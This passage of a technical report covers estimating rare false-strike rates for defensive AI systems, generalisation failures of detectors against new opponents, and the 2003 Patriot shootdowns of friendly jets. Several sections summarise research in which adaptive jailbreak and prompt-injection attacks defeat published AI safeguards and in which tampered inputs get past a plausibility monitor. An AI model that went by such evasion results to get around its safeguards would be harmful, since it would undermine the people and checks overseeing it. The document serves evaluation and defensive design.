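Setting α to −1 gives the later version, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go beyond the earlier version and should make the failure more common.

ALE picks a value α* at which failures are frequent but not yet near 100%, using a scan that requires nobody to judge the outputs. The testers then judge one batch of about 1,000 outputs. The batch gives the failure rate *P** and, from the token probabilities of the failed outputs, the slope *s* at which the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. The rate at any other setting follows from a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

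P(α) = P* × e^((α − α*)s)

In one illustration, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) failed at an α* of 4.5. If the slope were 2, the earlier version's failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−9), or about 1.5 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

In the tests, versions of Qwen3-8B wrote short pieces of code, and a security flaw counted as a failure. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the failure rate found by direct counting, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

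Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same batches, which shows what missed routes do in practice. These are five of the 12 targets in their harder set of tasks:

| Rate by direct count | Share of real failures whose form appeared in the altered batch | Extrapolated rate ÷ direct count | Reweighted rate ÷ direct count (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) |
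| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 (0.19 to 52) |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 (0.85 to 2.11) |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, with an interval far from the true rate. In the second, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation did better in both rows because it doesn't require observing every form of failure. It does require the line to stay straight, though, and its estimate was eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fourth. Importance sampling was reliable where the altered batch contained nearly all the forms of failure, but a developer could check this only by doing the long direct count that the method is meant to avoid.

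### Multiplying the probabilities of near misses

Subset simulation breaks one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely ones. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to an error. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are rising score levels, then

P(strike) = P(above L₁) × P(above L₂, given above L₁) × … × P(strike, given above the last level)

For a defensive AI, the score can be the one it compares with its firing threshold. In the earlier example, bystander scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4.

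1. The testers run a few thousand random encounters and find the score that the top tenth exceed, about 1.28. This is the first level.
2. They copy the encounters above that level and vary each copy slightly, for instance in speed or sensor noise. They reject any change that takes the score below the level, and accept the others in a way that keeps the encounters in their ordinary proportions.
3. They find the score that the top tenth of the new set exceed, about 2.33, and repeat. The next levels are about 3.09 and 3.72.
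4. About 32% of encounters above 3.72 also exceed 4. The estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000.

Estimating a rate of one in a million takes about six levels. At 20,000 runs per level, that is 120,000 runs instead of 100 million.

The score has to rise gradually along every route to an error, or subset simulation can miss a route, just as importance sampling can. Suppose a corrupted identification reply can make an ordinary airliner look like a missile in a single step. Before the reply arrives, the airliner scores no higher than any other, so the testers will have discarded most such flights at the first level.

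For some systems, nobody knows how to write a suitable score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) learns one from labelled examples of failures and normal cases, by measuring how close a new case lies to the failures in a neural network's internal representation. The method was first tested on a classifier that reads handwritten digits, whose true average error rate on slightly altered images was 0.40%. Conventional subset simulation estimated 0.96%, and the average error in SCARCE's estimates was 400 to 500 times smaller. But a rate of 0.40% is common enough to count directly, so this test provides little evidence of how well the method estimates rates of one in a million.

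The second test by Wang and colleagues estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules. For attacker shares between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 users, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, and they were low only because the researchers multiplied the measured success rate of attacks by an assumed share of attackers. When they switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating with labelled examples of the new style reduced it to 2.93%, but a developer who has never encountered the hostile system has no such examples.

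SCARCE also comes with a mathematical guarantee that, at 95% confidence, its estimate is no more than 20 times too high. The estimate could still be too low by any factor, which is the dangerous kind of error for false strikes.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested multilevel splitting on small language models with one to four layers. The models always chose the most likely token, and the inputs varied at random. The goal was to estimate the probability that an input would make the model choose a particular token, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Earlier researchers had established the true rates with about 4 billion random inputs per distribution.

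Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Another existing method tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens, and some estimates were far too low because it relied on an assumed distribution for the model's internal activations. Splitting usually performed best when Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions about equally, and the method that overestimated performed best when they penalised underestimates heavily. The developer of a defensive AI should set the penalty for underestimates before seeing the results.

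### Extending the tail of a risk score

Extreme-value extrapolation doesn't provoke any errors. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to forecast the riskiest input a model would meet in use from a much smaller test. For a defensive AI, the procedure would be:

1. Estimate the strike probability *p* for each bystander encounter in the test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
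3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of encounters that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one encounter in *n* exceeds, ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose the line gives a strike probability of 1 in a million for the riskiest 1% of encounters and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. On this scale, each tenfold reduction in that share of encounters multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, here two-thirds.

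| One encounter in … | has a strike probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Counting each band at its lower edge gives an estimate of about one false strike per two million encounters. About 80% of that risk comes from the riskiest 1 in 10,000 encounters, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably include none of these.

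Jones and colleagues tested forecasts with queries designed to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst results in use. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

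The bell-curve example shows how each assumption can fail. Suppose a developer records the scores of 1,000 bystanders and wants to estimate the false-strike rate at a threshold of 5. Bell-curve scores exceed 2.33 in 1% of cases and 3.09 in 0.1%. A straight line through those two points, with the share on a logarithmic scale, gives 3.2 false strikes per million. That is 11 times the true rate of 0.29 per million, because a bell curve falls faster than the line.

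Suppose the bystanders also include damaged aircraft, which make up 1 in 10,000 of them and have scores centred on 5. The system strikes half of these aircraft, which adds 50 false strikes per million bystanders. A test of 1,000 bystanders has about a 90% chance of containing no damaged aircraft. The line would then be unchanged, and its forecast of 3.2 per million would be about 16 times too low.

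Schwarzer and Niekum suggest making a model's tail easier to predict by training the model to reduce the forecast error directly. In two artificial settings where a rare, risky kind of input was usually missing from the test, this training cut the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that the training may lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so a developer would still need to check the model with measurements not used in training.

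### Randomness in the decision and in the encounter

The false-strike rate combines two kinds of randomness. If *s*(*x*) is the chance that the system strikes when it meets bystander encounter *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the share of bystander encounters that are of that kind, then

f = sum over all x of P(x) × s(x)

For a fixed encounter, *s*(*x*) depends only on the system, so the developer can measure it as precisely as the computing budget allows by running the system repeatedly on the same log file or radar track. In conventional software that always gives the same answer to the same input, *s*(*x*) is 0 or 1, and all the randomness is in the encounters. Running the system more often does not help to estimate *P*(*x*), because *P*(*x*) is a property of the world and, during a conflict, depends partly on the opponent.

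The studies differ in which kind of randomness they measured:

| Study | What varied | What the testers fixed or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Reichherzer and colleagues | The model's output | The input |
| Parulekar and Liu | The input | The distribution of inputs |
| Jones and colleagues | The input and the output | Inputs in use come from the same distribution as in the test |
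| Wang and colleagues, on language models | The attacks and the replies | The share of users who are attackers |
| Dietrich and colleagues, on cruise control | The cars' starting conditions | All starting conditions are equally likely |

None of them measured which inputs a new opponent would cause. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no intention of tricking the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate of the error rate for one wording of a log entry may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another wording.

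Suppose a developer has measured *s*(*x*) perfectly for two kinds of bystander encounter. The system strikes once in 10 million ordinary encounters and once in 10,000 encounters where jamming has degraded the signal. If 0.1% of encounters are jammed, the false-strike rate is 0.2 per million, well within the Patriot example's limit of 2.2. If 10% are jammed, the rate is about 10 per million, a fiftyfold increase with the same system and no measurement error. An estimate from any of the three methods therefore depends on the assumed mix of encounters, and the mix can matter more than the factor of three that separates a good estimate from a poor one.

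### What to report with the estimate

As with a simulated rate, the developer should report the assumed mix of encounters, its source and a separate rate for each kind of encounter. It also helps to report how much the mix can change before the system exceeds its limit. In the jamming example, this happens when more than about 2.1% of bystander encounters are jammed. A commander may be able to judge whether jamming is likely to stay below that level.

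For importance sampling, the report should include the effective number of errors. This is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, using only the runs that ended in an error. Ninety false strikes with equal weights count as 90. If one of them carries half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, they count as about four, and the estimate depends mostly on one run. The estimate can still be poor when the effective number is high, because a route to error that never appeared in the runs has no weight to include. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their own version of this measure.

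The developer should therefore also list the routes to a false strike that occurred in the altered runs and compare them with those found by other means, such as red teams, adaptive stress testing or past accidents. If a red team caused a false strike by flying a drone close behind a friendly aircraft, and no altered run includes that situation, the estimate omits a known risk.

The developer can also check the method on errors common enough to count directly. They could lower the firing threshold until about 1 bystander in 1,000 triggers a strike decision, then compare the method's estimate with a count from 100,000 ordinary runs. A mismatch is a good reason to reject the method. Passing this check doesn't guarantee accuracy at one in a million, because errors at the higher threshold may mostly arise in different ways.

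Finally, the report should give the number of unaltered runs and the upper bound they support by themselves. For example, a developer might estimate an error rate of one in a million by importance sampling and also have 300,000 error-free unaltered runs, which support an upper bound of 10 in a million. The estimate holds only if the altered runs reached every important route, an assumption the bound doesn't need. The bound applies only to the mix of encounters in the unaltered runs.

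## Why a good test result may not hold against a new opponent

A new opponent can change which radar tracks and log entries a finished system receives, though not how the system responds to any particular one. Some of these may be of kinds that no trial included. If the system responds badly to them, its good test results will not predict how it performs against that opponent.

### Learning the marks of the test opponents

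Training rewards a detector for using any feature that separates hostile examples from harmless ones, even one that has nothing to do with hostility. If developers remove one such feature, the detector may switch to another.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small intrusion detectors on traffic from one industrial test network and ran them unchanged on two others. Because detectors are known to rely too heavily on port numbers, which direct traffic to particular programs, the researchers replaced the numbers with four broad categories. The two detectors they examined then relied mostly on those categories. One detector's strongest cue was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the first network but only 0.42% and 0.09% on the other two.

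All four detectors caught about 95% of attacks on their home network and 46% to 61% on the first new network. On the second new network, they caught 67% to 98%, but they also flagged almost all the harmless traffic. That network's records lacked one group of fields, which the researchers filled with zeros, so the detectors might have done better there with complete records.

A good test result may also not hold with a new camera. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested detectors that look for drones in thermal video. Some cameras print text, such as the time, on the picture, and single characters of that text sometimes triggered a detection. A camera that prints its text differently could therefore change the false-alarm rate even if the sky stays the same.

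In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) reports that some detectors recognised cross-site scripting, an attack that hides code in the content of a web request, even though the data did not include that content. Campos suspects that the detectors had learned the timing or packet sizes of the tool that generated the attacks. If so, they would probably miss the same attack made with another tool.

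### Sorting the new into old categories

A classifier with a fixed list of categories has to put everything into one of them. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) notes that conventional classifiers of drone radio signals often mislabel unfamiliar signals with high confidence, so requiring high confidence before a strike gives limited protection. The Patriot air defense system made this kind of misclassification in 2003, when it classed two friendly jets as missiles.

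The detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested consistently mistook aircraft for drones, even in video from the collection they were trained on. When a detector was trained and tested on the same collection, 3% of its alarms were false. Detectors trained on other collections had up to 76% false alarms on that collection. These figures are one minus precision, so they also depend on how many real drones the detectors found.

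New attacks cause the same difficulty. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used about 1.7 million records of network connections to train four types of detector on five families of attack at a time and test them on a sixth. Zaro set each detection threshold to allow false alarms on about 1% of harmless connections. Zaro also altered known attacks, within limits, to try to evade the detectors.

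| Detector | Known attacks caught | Altered known attacks caught (worst case) | Attacks from an unseen family caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Testers sometimes use altered versions of known attacks in place of new ones. Zaro's original plan did the same, with unseen attack families added only as a check, but the altered attacks were far too easy to detect. On a second dataset, three of the detectors caught 83%, 71% and 29% of attacks from unseen families, so detection still dropped, though by varying amounts.

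Chance also affected the results. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans (probes for open services on a computer) in two training runs, and 23% to 26% in the other three. The runs differed only in random choices, such as which records went into training. A developer who trains a system only once cannot tell whether that run was one of the better or worse ones.

These are missed attacks, not false strikes, but they give operators a reason to lower the threshold. The boosted trees caught only 10% of unseen port scans, although a port scan scored higher than a harmless connection 95% of the time, so on average about 5% of harmless connections scored higher than a given scan. Operators who lowered the threshold far enough to catch a typical scan would get roughly five times as many false alarms.

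*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar drop for detection rules tuned by hand or by software. Its testers wrote 26 types of attack in two batches and stopped changing the rules after the first batch of 16. Four tuned systems caught 85% to 97% of the first batch and 22% to 30% of the second.

AI safeguards can also do well on published tests but poorly on new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten models that screen requests for harmful content. The best model classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, in a model that classified only 56.2% of the published prompts correctly. The new prompts were written to get past safeguards, so they were probably harder as well as unfamiliar.

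### Disguise and incrimination

None of those attacks was adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each safeguard, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the safeguards failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them had stopped about 99% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

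Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power and many attempts. An opponent meeting a defence for the first time would probably do worse. Still, catching new attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch attackers who have studied it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector for unfamiliar unsafe requests, then reports that an adaptive attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful tasks with one model and 94% with another. The detector flagged none of them, and the paper claims no robustness against such attackers.

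An opponent can use the same kind of search to make a bystander look hostile. The closest measurement comes from *ConfGuard* (2026), which studies AI agents that read sensor data and order engine repairs. A false alarm there means a repair order for a healthy engine. An attacker who tampered slightly with the readings could typically make an engine appear 67 operating cycles closer to failure, but only 8.8 cycles further from it, so making a healthy engine look faulty was much easier than hiding a failing one. This imbalance was measured on one prediction model and may not hold for radar or network defences. To find out, a developer would have to test whether an opponent can make bystanders look hostile, as well as whether hostile systems can disguise themselves.

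*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the possible causes of mass fratricide. Every copy of a weapon has the same weaknesses, so an opponent who finds a way to provoke one false strike can repeat it wherever that weapon is in use. In a trial, the same weakness might appear only once in a million encounters and look like a chance error.

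### Bystanders behave differently under attack

An attack causes many harmless people and aircraft to behave at once in ways that can look hostile, and a peacetime trial contains few such cases. After a network intrusion, a company's employees reset their passwords, copy important files to safety and let outside consultants log in from unfamiliar addresses, and each of these actions resembles a stage of an intrusion. During an air attack, airliners divert to airports they seldom use, and rescue helicopters fly low and off their usual routes.

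Harmless behaviour changes over time even without an attack. Zaro set the threshold on the earlier part of each recording, aiming for 1% false alarms, but the false alarm rate on later traffic was 1.4% to 1.6%. The recordings covered only five days on one network.

### A threshold tuned to the tests

If a developer sets the firing threshold using the test bystanders, the false-alarm rate may be higher on other bystanders. *Beyond AUROC* tested this kind of threshold on detectors that look for jailbreak attempts in a language model's internal signals. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the language model.

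Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but on one model it also cut the average share of attacks caught from 97% to 57%. For some attacks, the share caught depended heavily on small changes in the false-alarm rate. On the same model, the detector caught 11% of one attack family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%.

Several of these studies also tested detectors on new harmless traffic. The rates below for Campos and for Hakim and colleagues are calculated from their published hit rates and accuracy or precision.

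| Study and change | False alarms on familiar harmless traffic | False alarms on new harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Zaro: later traffic, same network | 1% | 1.4% to 1.6% |
| Campos: whole days or attack campaigns held out | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Campos: a closely related dataset | 0.1% | 8% to 11% |
| *Beyond AUROC*: real users' prompts | 5% | 12% to 27% |
| Hakim and colleagues: first new network | 0.7% | 34% to 56% |
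| Hakim and colleagues: second new network | 0.7% | 98% to 99% |

The original data behind Campos's figures contained labelling errors, which probably explain much of the rise in the false-alarm rate to 2.9%. On a corrected version of the data, the rate with held-out days was only about 0.3%.

Precision can't replace these rates because it also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. A random forest trained on the 2017 dataset and tested on the 2018 one had a precision of 90%, while one trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data had a precision of 54%. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 11% and 8%. The precision differed mainly because attacks made up more than half of the 2018 data and about a fifth of the 2017 data.

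### How much worse the rate can get

Suppose that every kind of bystander encounter in use also appeared in testing, and that none is more than *W* times as common in use as it was in testing. In the earlier notation, with *P*(*x*) for the share of encounters of kind *x* and *s*(*x*) for the chance of a strike,

f in use = Σ P_use(x) × s(x) ≤ Σ W × P_test(x) × s(x) = W × f in testing

The false-strike rate can therefore rise by a factor of at most *W*. In the earlier jamming example, jammed encounters rose from 0.1% to 10% of the total, so *W* was 100. The rate in testing was 0.2 per million, so the limit was 20 per million, and the actual rate was about 10. The rate reaches the limit only if all the false strikes come from the kinds of encounter that became *W* times as common.

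A developer can use this to allow for change. Staying within the Patriot limit of 2.2 per million with a *W* of 10 requires a tested bound of 0.22 per million, which takes about 13.5 million error-free encounters instead of 1.35 million. The kinds must also be narrow enough that the strike rate within each stays the same. For example, "jammed aircraft" is too broad if the next opponent has a stronger jammer.

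An opponent who looks for weaknesses can make *W* very large. If one in a million test encounters has the features that provoke a false strike, and an opponent learns to create those features in one encounter in a hundred, *W* is 10,000. If a kind of encounter never occurred in testing, *W* has no finite value for it.

A second bound covers those. Let ε be the untested share, the fraction of bystander encounters in use that fall under conditions no test covered. Let *p* be the upper bound from testing and *q* the strike rate in the untested conditions. Then

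f in use ≤ (1 − ε)p + εq

Take *p* as 3 in 100,000, from 100,000 error-free encounters, and ε as 1%. If nothing is known about *q*, it could be as high as 1, and the bound is

0.99 × 0.00003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, more than 300 times the tested figure. Further trials under the tested conditions hardly help. A hundred million of them would bring *p* close to zero and leave the bound at 1%.

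To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, *q* must satisfy

q ≤ (0.0001 − 0.99 × 0.00003) / 0.01 ≈ 0.007

so the system may strike at most about 0.7% of the bystanders it meets in unfamiliar conditions. For the Patriot limit, *q* could be no higher than about 0.02%, even if *p* were zero.

By the rule of three, about 430 error-free encounters would support a *q* of 0.7%. Unfamiliar encounters are hard to find, because a condition is no longer untested once a trial includes it. Developers can approximate them by holding out whole kinds of bystander, as they do with families of attacker. But if the system tends to treat all bystanders of one kind alike, the 430 encounters need to cover about 430 different kinds of bystander.

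Developers also have to estimate ε. One standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, counts the kinds of encounter that appear only once in a sample. If 1,000 of 100,000 recorded encounters are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 1%. This estimate applies to further encounters from the same source, so it does not predict how many new kinds an opponent will create.

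The two bounds can combine. If familiar encounters also shift by a factor of *W*, the first term becomes (1 − ε)*Wp*. Even a *W* of 3 lowers the *q* required to stay within 1 in 10,000 from 0.7% to about 0.1%.

### What a new opponent cannot avoid

The worst case in these bounds may be far too pessimistic, because even a new kind of opponent has to do certain things to cause harm. A drone carrying a bomb has to approach its target, and an intruder has to copy data to steal it. A defensive AI that strikes only in response to such behaviour does not need to recognise the opponent.

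Some of Zaro's results support this. On the first dataset, all four detectors caught every unseen distributed flooding attack, in which many computers send traffic until a site stops working. Such an attack needs a large volume of traffic to succeed, although Zaro points out that the training data still contained similar-looking floods from single sources. On the second dataset, the random forest caught all of the distributed floods and the boosted trees caught 94%, but the convolutional network caught only 41%, even though the attacks showed the same behaviour.

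False strikes depend mainly on how often bystanders do the things the system treats as signs of hostility. A popular sale can flood a website, a nightly backup copies a lot of data, and a landing airliner flies straight at the airport. It helps to require several signs together, such as approaching, ignoring a warning and entering a closed zone, but the more signs a system waits for, the less time it has to act. A drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers 2 kilometres in 48 seconds. If the last sign is crossing a line 500 metres out, only 12 seconds are left.

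Physics also limits how well a hostile system can disguise itself. A ballistic missile cannot fly like an airliner, and a drone with a heavy bomb cannot manoeuvre like a pigeon. These limits could rule out many mistakes at close range with good sensors, but fewer at long range. The survey *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) reports that cameras often confuse drones with birds and airborne debris, whose outlines and paths look similar, especially at a distance. Physical limits also don't help distinguish a hobbyist's drone from an armed one of the same model. Attacks on computer networks face very few limits of this kind.

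Physics limits what an object can do, but it doesn't always limit the data that reaches the system. The ConfGuard monitor checks whether an engine's predicted wear is physically plausible. Attackers who tampered with sensor readings could cause a false alarm every time without the monitor, but 14% of the time with it. An attacker who knew about the check and kept each change plausible still succeeded 64% of the time. This idealised attacker had more control than a real one probably would, so 64% is an upper limit for this test.

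The third argument is that bystanders can identify themselves. Aircraft have transponders, and a company can give its customers' AI agents digital credentials. The fixed rule suggested earlier blocks strikes on anything that gives a valid reply, so it protects even kinds of bystanders the developer never imagined. This rule reduces the dependence on test conditions more than any other measure does.

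The remaining bystanders are those whose identification fails. Suppose identification fails on 1 friendly flight in 1,000, and the system strikes 1% of the friendly aircraft that give no reply. The false-strike rate is then 1 in 100,000, more than four times the Patriot limit. If battle damage and jamming raise the identification failure rate to 1 in 10, the false-strike rate becomes 1 in 1,000. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that when the British Tornado was shot down, either the aircraft's identification or the battery's ability to receive it had failed.

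When an identification system is reliable, designers may also be tempted to treat any object that doesn't reply as hostile. In the 2003 war, there were 41,000 friendly sorties. If identification had failed on 1 in 1,000 of them, about 41 friendly aircraft would have failed to reply, compared with nine hostile missiles, so more than 80% of the silent objects would have been friendly.

A rule against striking systems that show credentials lowers the false-strike rate partly by letting more attacks through, because an opponent who steals a credential is also spared. Civilians and neutral parties often have no credentials to show.

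### Holding fire when something is unfamiliar

The most direct way to lower *q* is to make the system hold fire whenever it meets something unlike its test encounters. If it recognises a share *d* of unfamiliar bystanders as unfamiliar, and would strike a share *s* of the rest, then

q = (1 − d) × s

With an *s* of 50%, reaching a *q* of 0.7% requires a *d* of at least 98.6%.

That figure is hard to reach. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports 96.08% accuracy in identifying drone radio signals when the test included unknown types. That accuracy is also lowered by mistaking one known type for another, so it is not the same as *d*. If *d* were 96%, *q* would be 2% and the overall bound would be about 2.3 in 10,000, more than twice the target.

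Another approach compares the system's output with that of a second model and raises an alert when the two keep disagreeing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a detection sensitivity of up to 93.9% for this method. In a small test, attackers who targeted both models at once succeeded in 11 of 20 cases. A hostile system has an easier task against a rule that holds fire on unfamiliar systems, because it benefits from looking unfamiliar.

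The rule's main drawback is that the defensive AI also holds fire on new opponents, because they are unfamiliar too. Suppose new opponents carry out 30 of every 100 attacks, and the AI stops 95% of familiar attacks and 40% of new ones, or about 79 in total. If it now holds fire on 90% of unfamiliar encounters, it stops only 4% of the new attacks and about 68 in total, so 11 more get through. If *q* falls from 5% to 0.5%, the false-strike bound falls from 5.3 to 0.8 in 10,000. For every 100 attacks, the rule could then prevent up to about 450 false strikes at a site that meets a million bystanders, but only four or five at a site that meets 10,000.

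A rule that holds fire on anything unfamiliar may spare fewer new attackers than expected, because its detector may not flag them as unfamiliar. Zaro tested two detectors that learn only what harmless traffic looks like and flag whatever departs from it. When they could flag no more than 1% of harmless connections, they caught on average just 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks, because harmless traffic includes so many oddities that most attacks did not stand out. A rule that holds fire when such a detector flags something would rarely spare a new attacker, but it might rarely spare a new bystander either.

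Striking whatever looks unusual would be far worse. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a test, using simulated insider threats, of a system that compared activity with baselines. The system caught 89% of 70 cases, but it also raised 291 false alarms a day, and only 0.5% of its alarms were correct.

A system can still act while holding fire. Brookings describes a proposal by Larry Lewis, a defence analyst, for "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed machine moves closer for a better look instead of firing early in self-defence. This shifts the risk from bystanders to the machine. It suits a drone the military is willing to lose, but not a battery protecting a hospital from a missile seconds away.

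The system can also hand the decision to a person. Since the 2003 incidents, the US Army has required operators to decide whether to fire on aircraft, but Patriot can still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. In those incidents, Patriot misclassified the friendly jets as these two types of missile. A rule for holding fire that depends on the system's own classification fails when that classification is wrong, so the check for unfamiliarity needs separate evidence, such as data from a second sensor.

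Holding fire also gives developers time to learn about the new opponent. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for AI agents that writes new detection rules after an attack gets through and tests each rule on harmless examples before using it. The updating version greatly reduced successful attacks in three settings when the attacks used techniques absent from its original rules, while the fixed version remained vulnerable. The defence is not guaranteed to stop future attacks, and it has to encounter a new technique before it can learn from it. Each new rule also changes the defence, so the bystander trials have to be run again.

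## What happened when tested defences met real opponents

Patriot's two false strikes in 2003 are the best-documented case of a tested defence hitting bystanders in a real war. The US military had already tested the system around friendly aircraft in exercises, where it made similar mistakes.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew requested an identification signal, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

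Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply identifying them as friendly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the rules for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad rules are a natural choice when nobody knows exactly which weapons the opponent will use, but they put more bystanders at risk. The software also worked as programmed, so it would have passed a test against its specification.

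The board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had checked the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any request during the flight. A procedure existed for aircraft that could not identify themselves, but the airmen could follow it only if they knew about the fault.

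Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which the board thought might explain the missing codes. Without that equipment, the crew also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. One missing shipment may therefore have weakened two protections. A developer who multiplied their separate failure rates would have underestimated the chance of losing both.

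If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. The crew had learned to react quickly. US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

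### The F/A-18

As a safeguard, commanders then had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard failed eleven days after the first shootdown.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare to fire. They were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

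In Central Command's account, people decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's the software fired on an order meant as preparation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch.

The two accounts may describe the same radar fault. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, reports that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. A trial with a single radar could not have revealed this.

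Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone involved more confident. Agreement between radars is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each radar shows a false missile track on 1 flight in 1,000. Two independent radars would both show one on 1 flight in a million, but if the same interference affects both, they could still both show one on 1 flight in 1,000.

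Riggs (2004), a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion involved but left before the shootdown. *Blue On Blue* cites Army sources who said that the track looked more credible than any earlier false one, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. Another page of the display would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

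### What the tests found and what they missed

Two exercises had already shown that Patriot might attack friendly forces. In March 2000, it targeted friendly aircraft twice, a military spokesperson told Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In April 2002, it again carried out simulated attacks on friendly forces.

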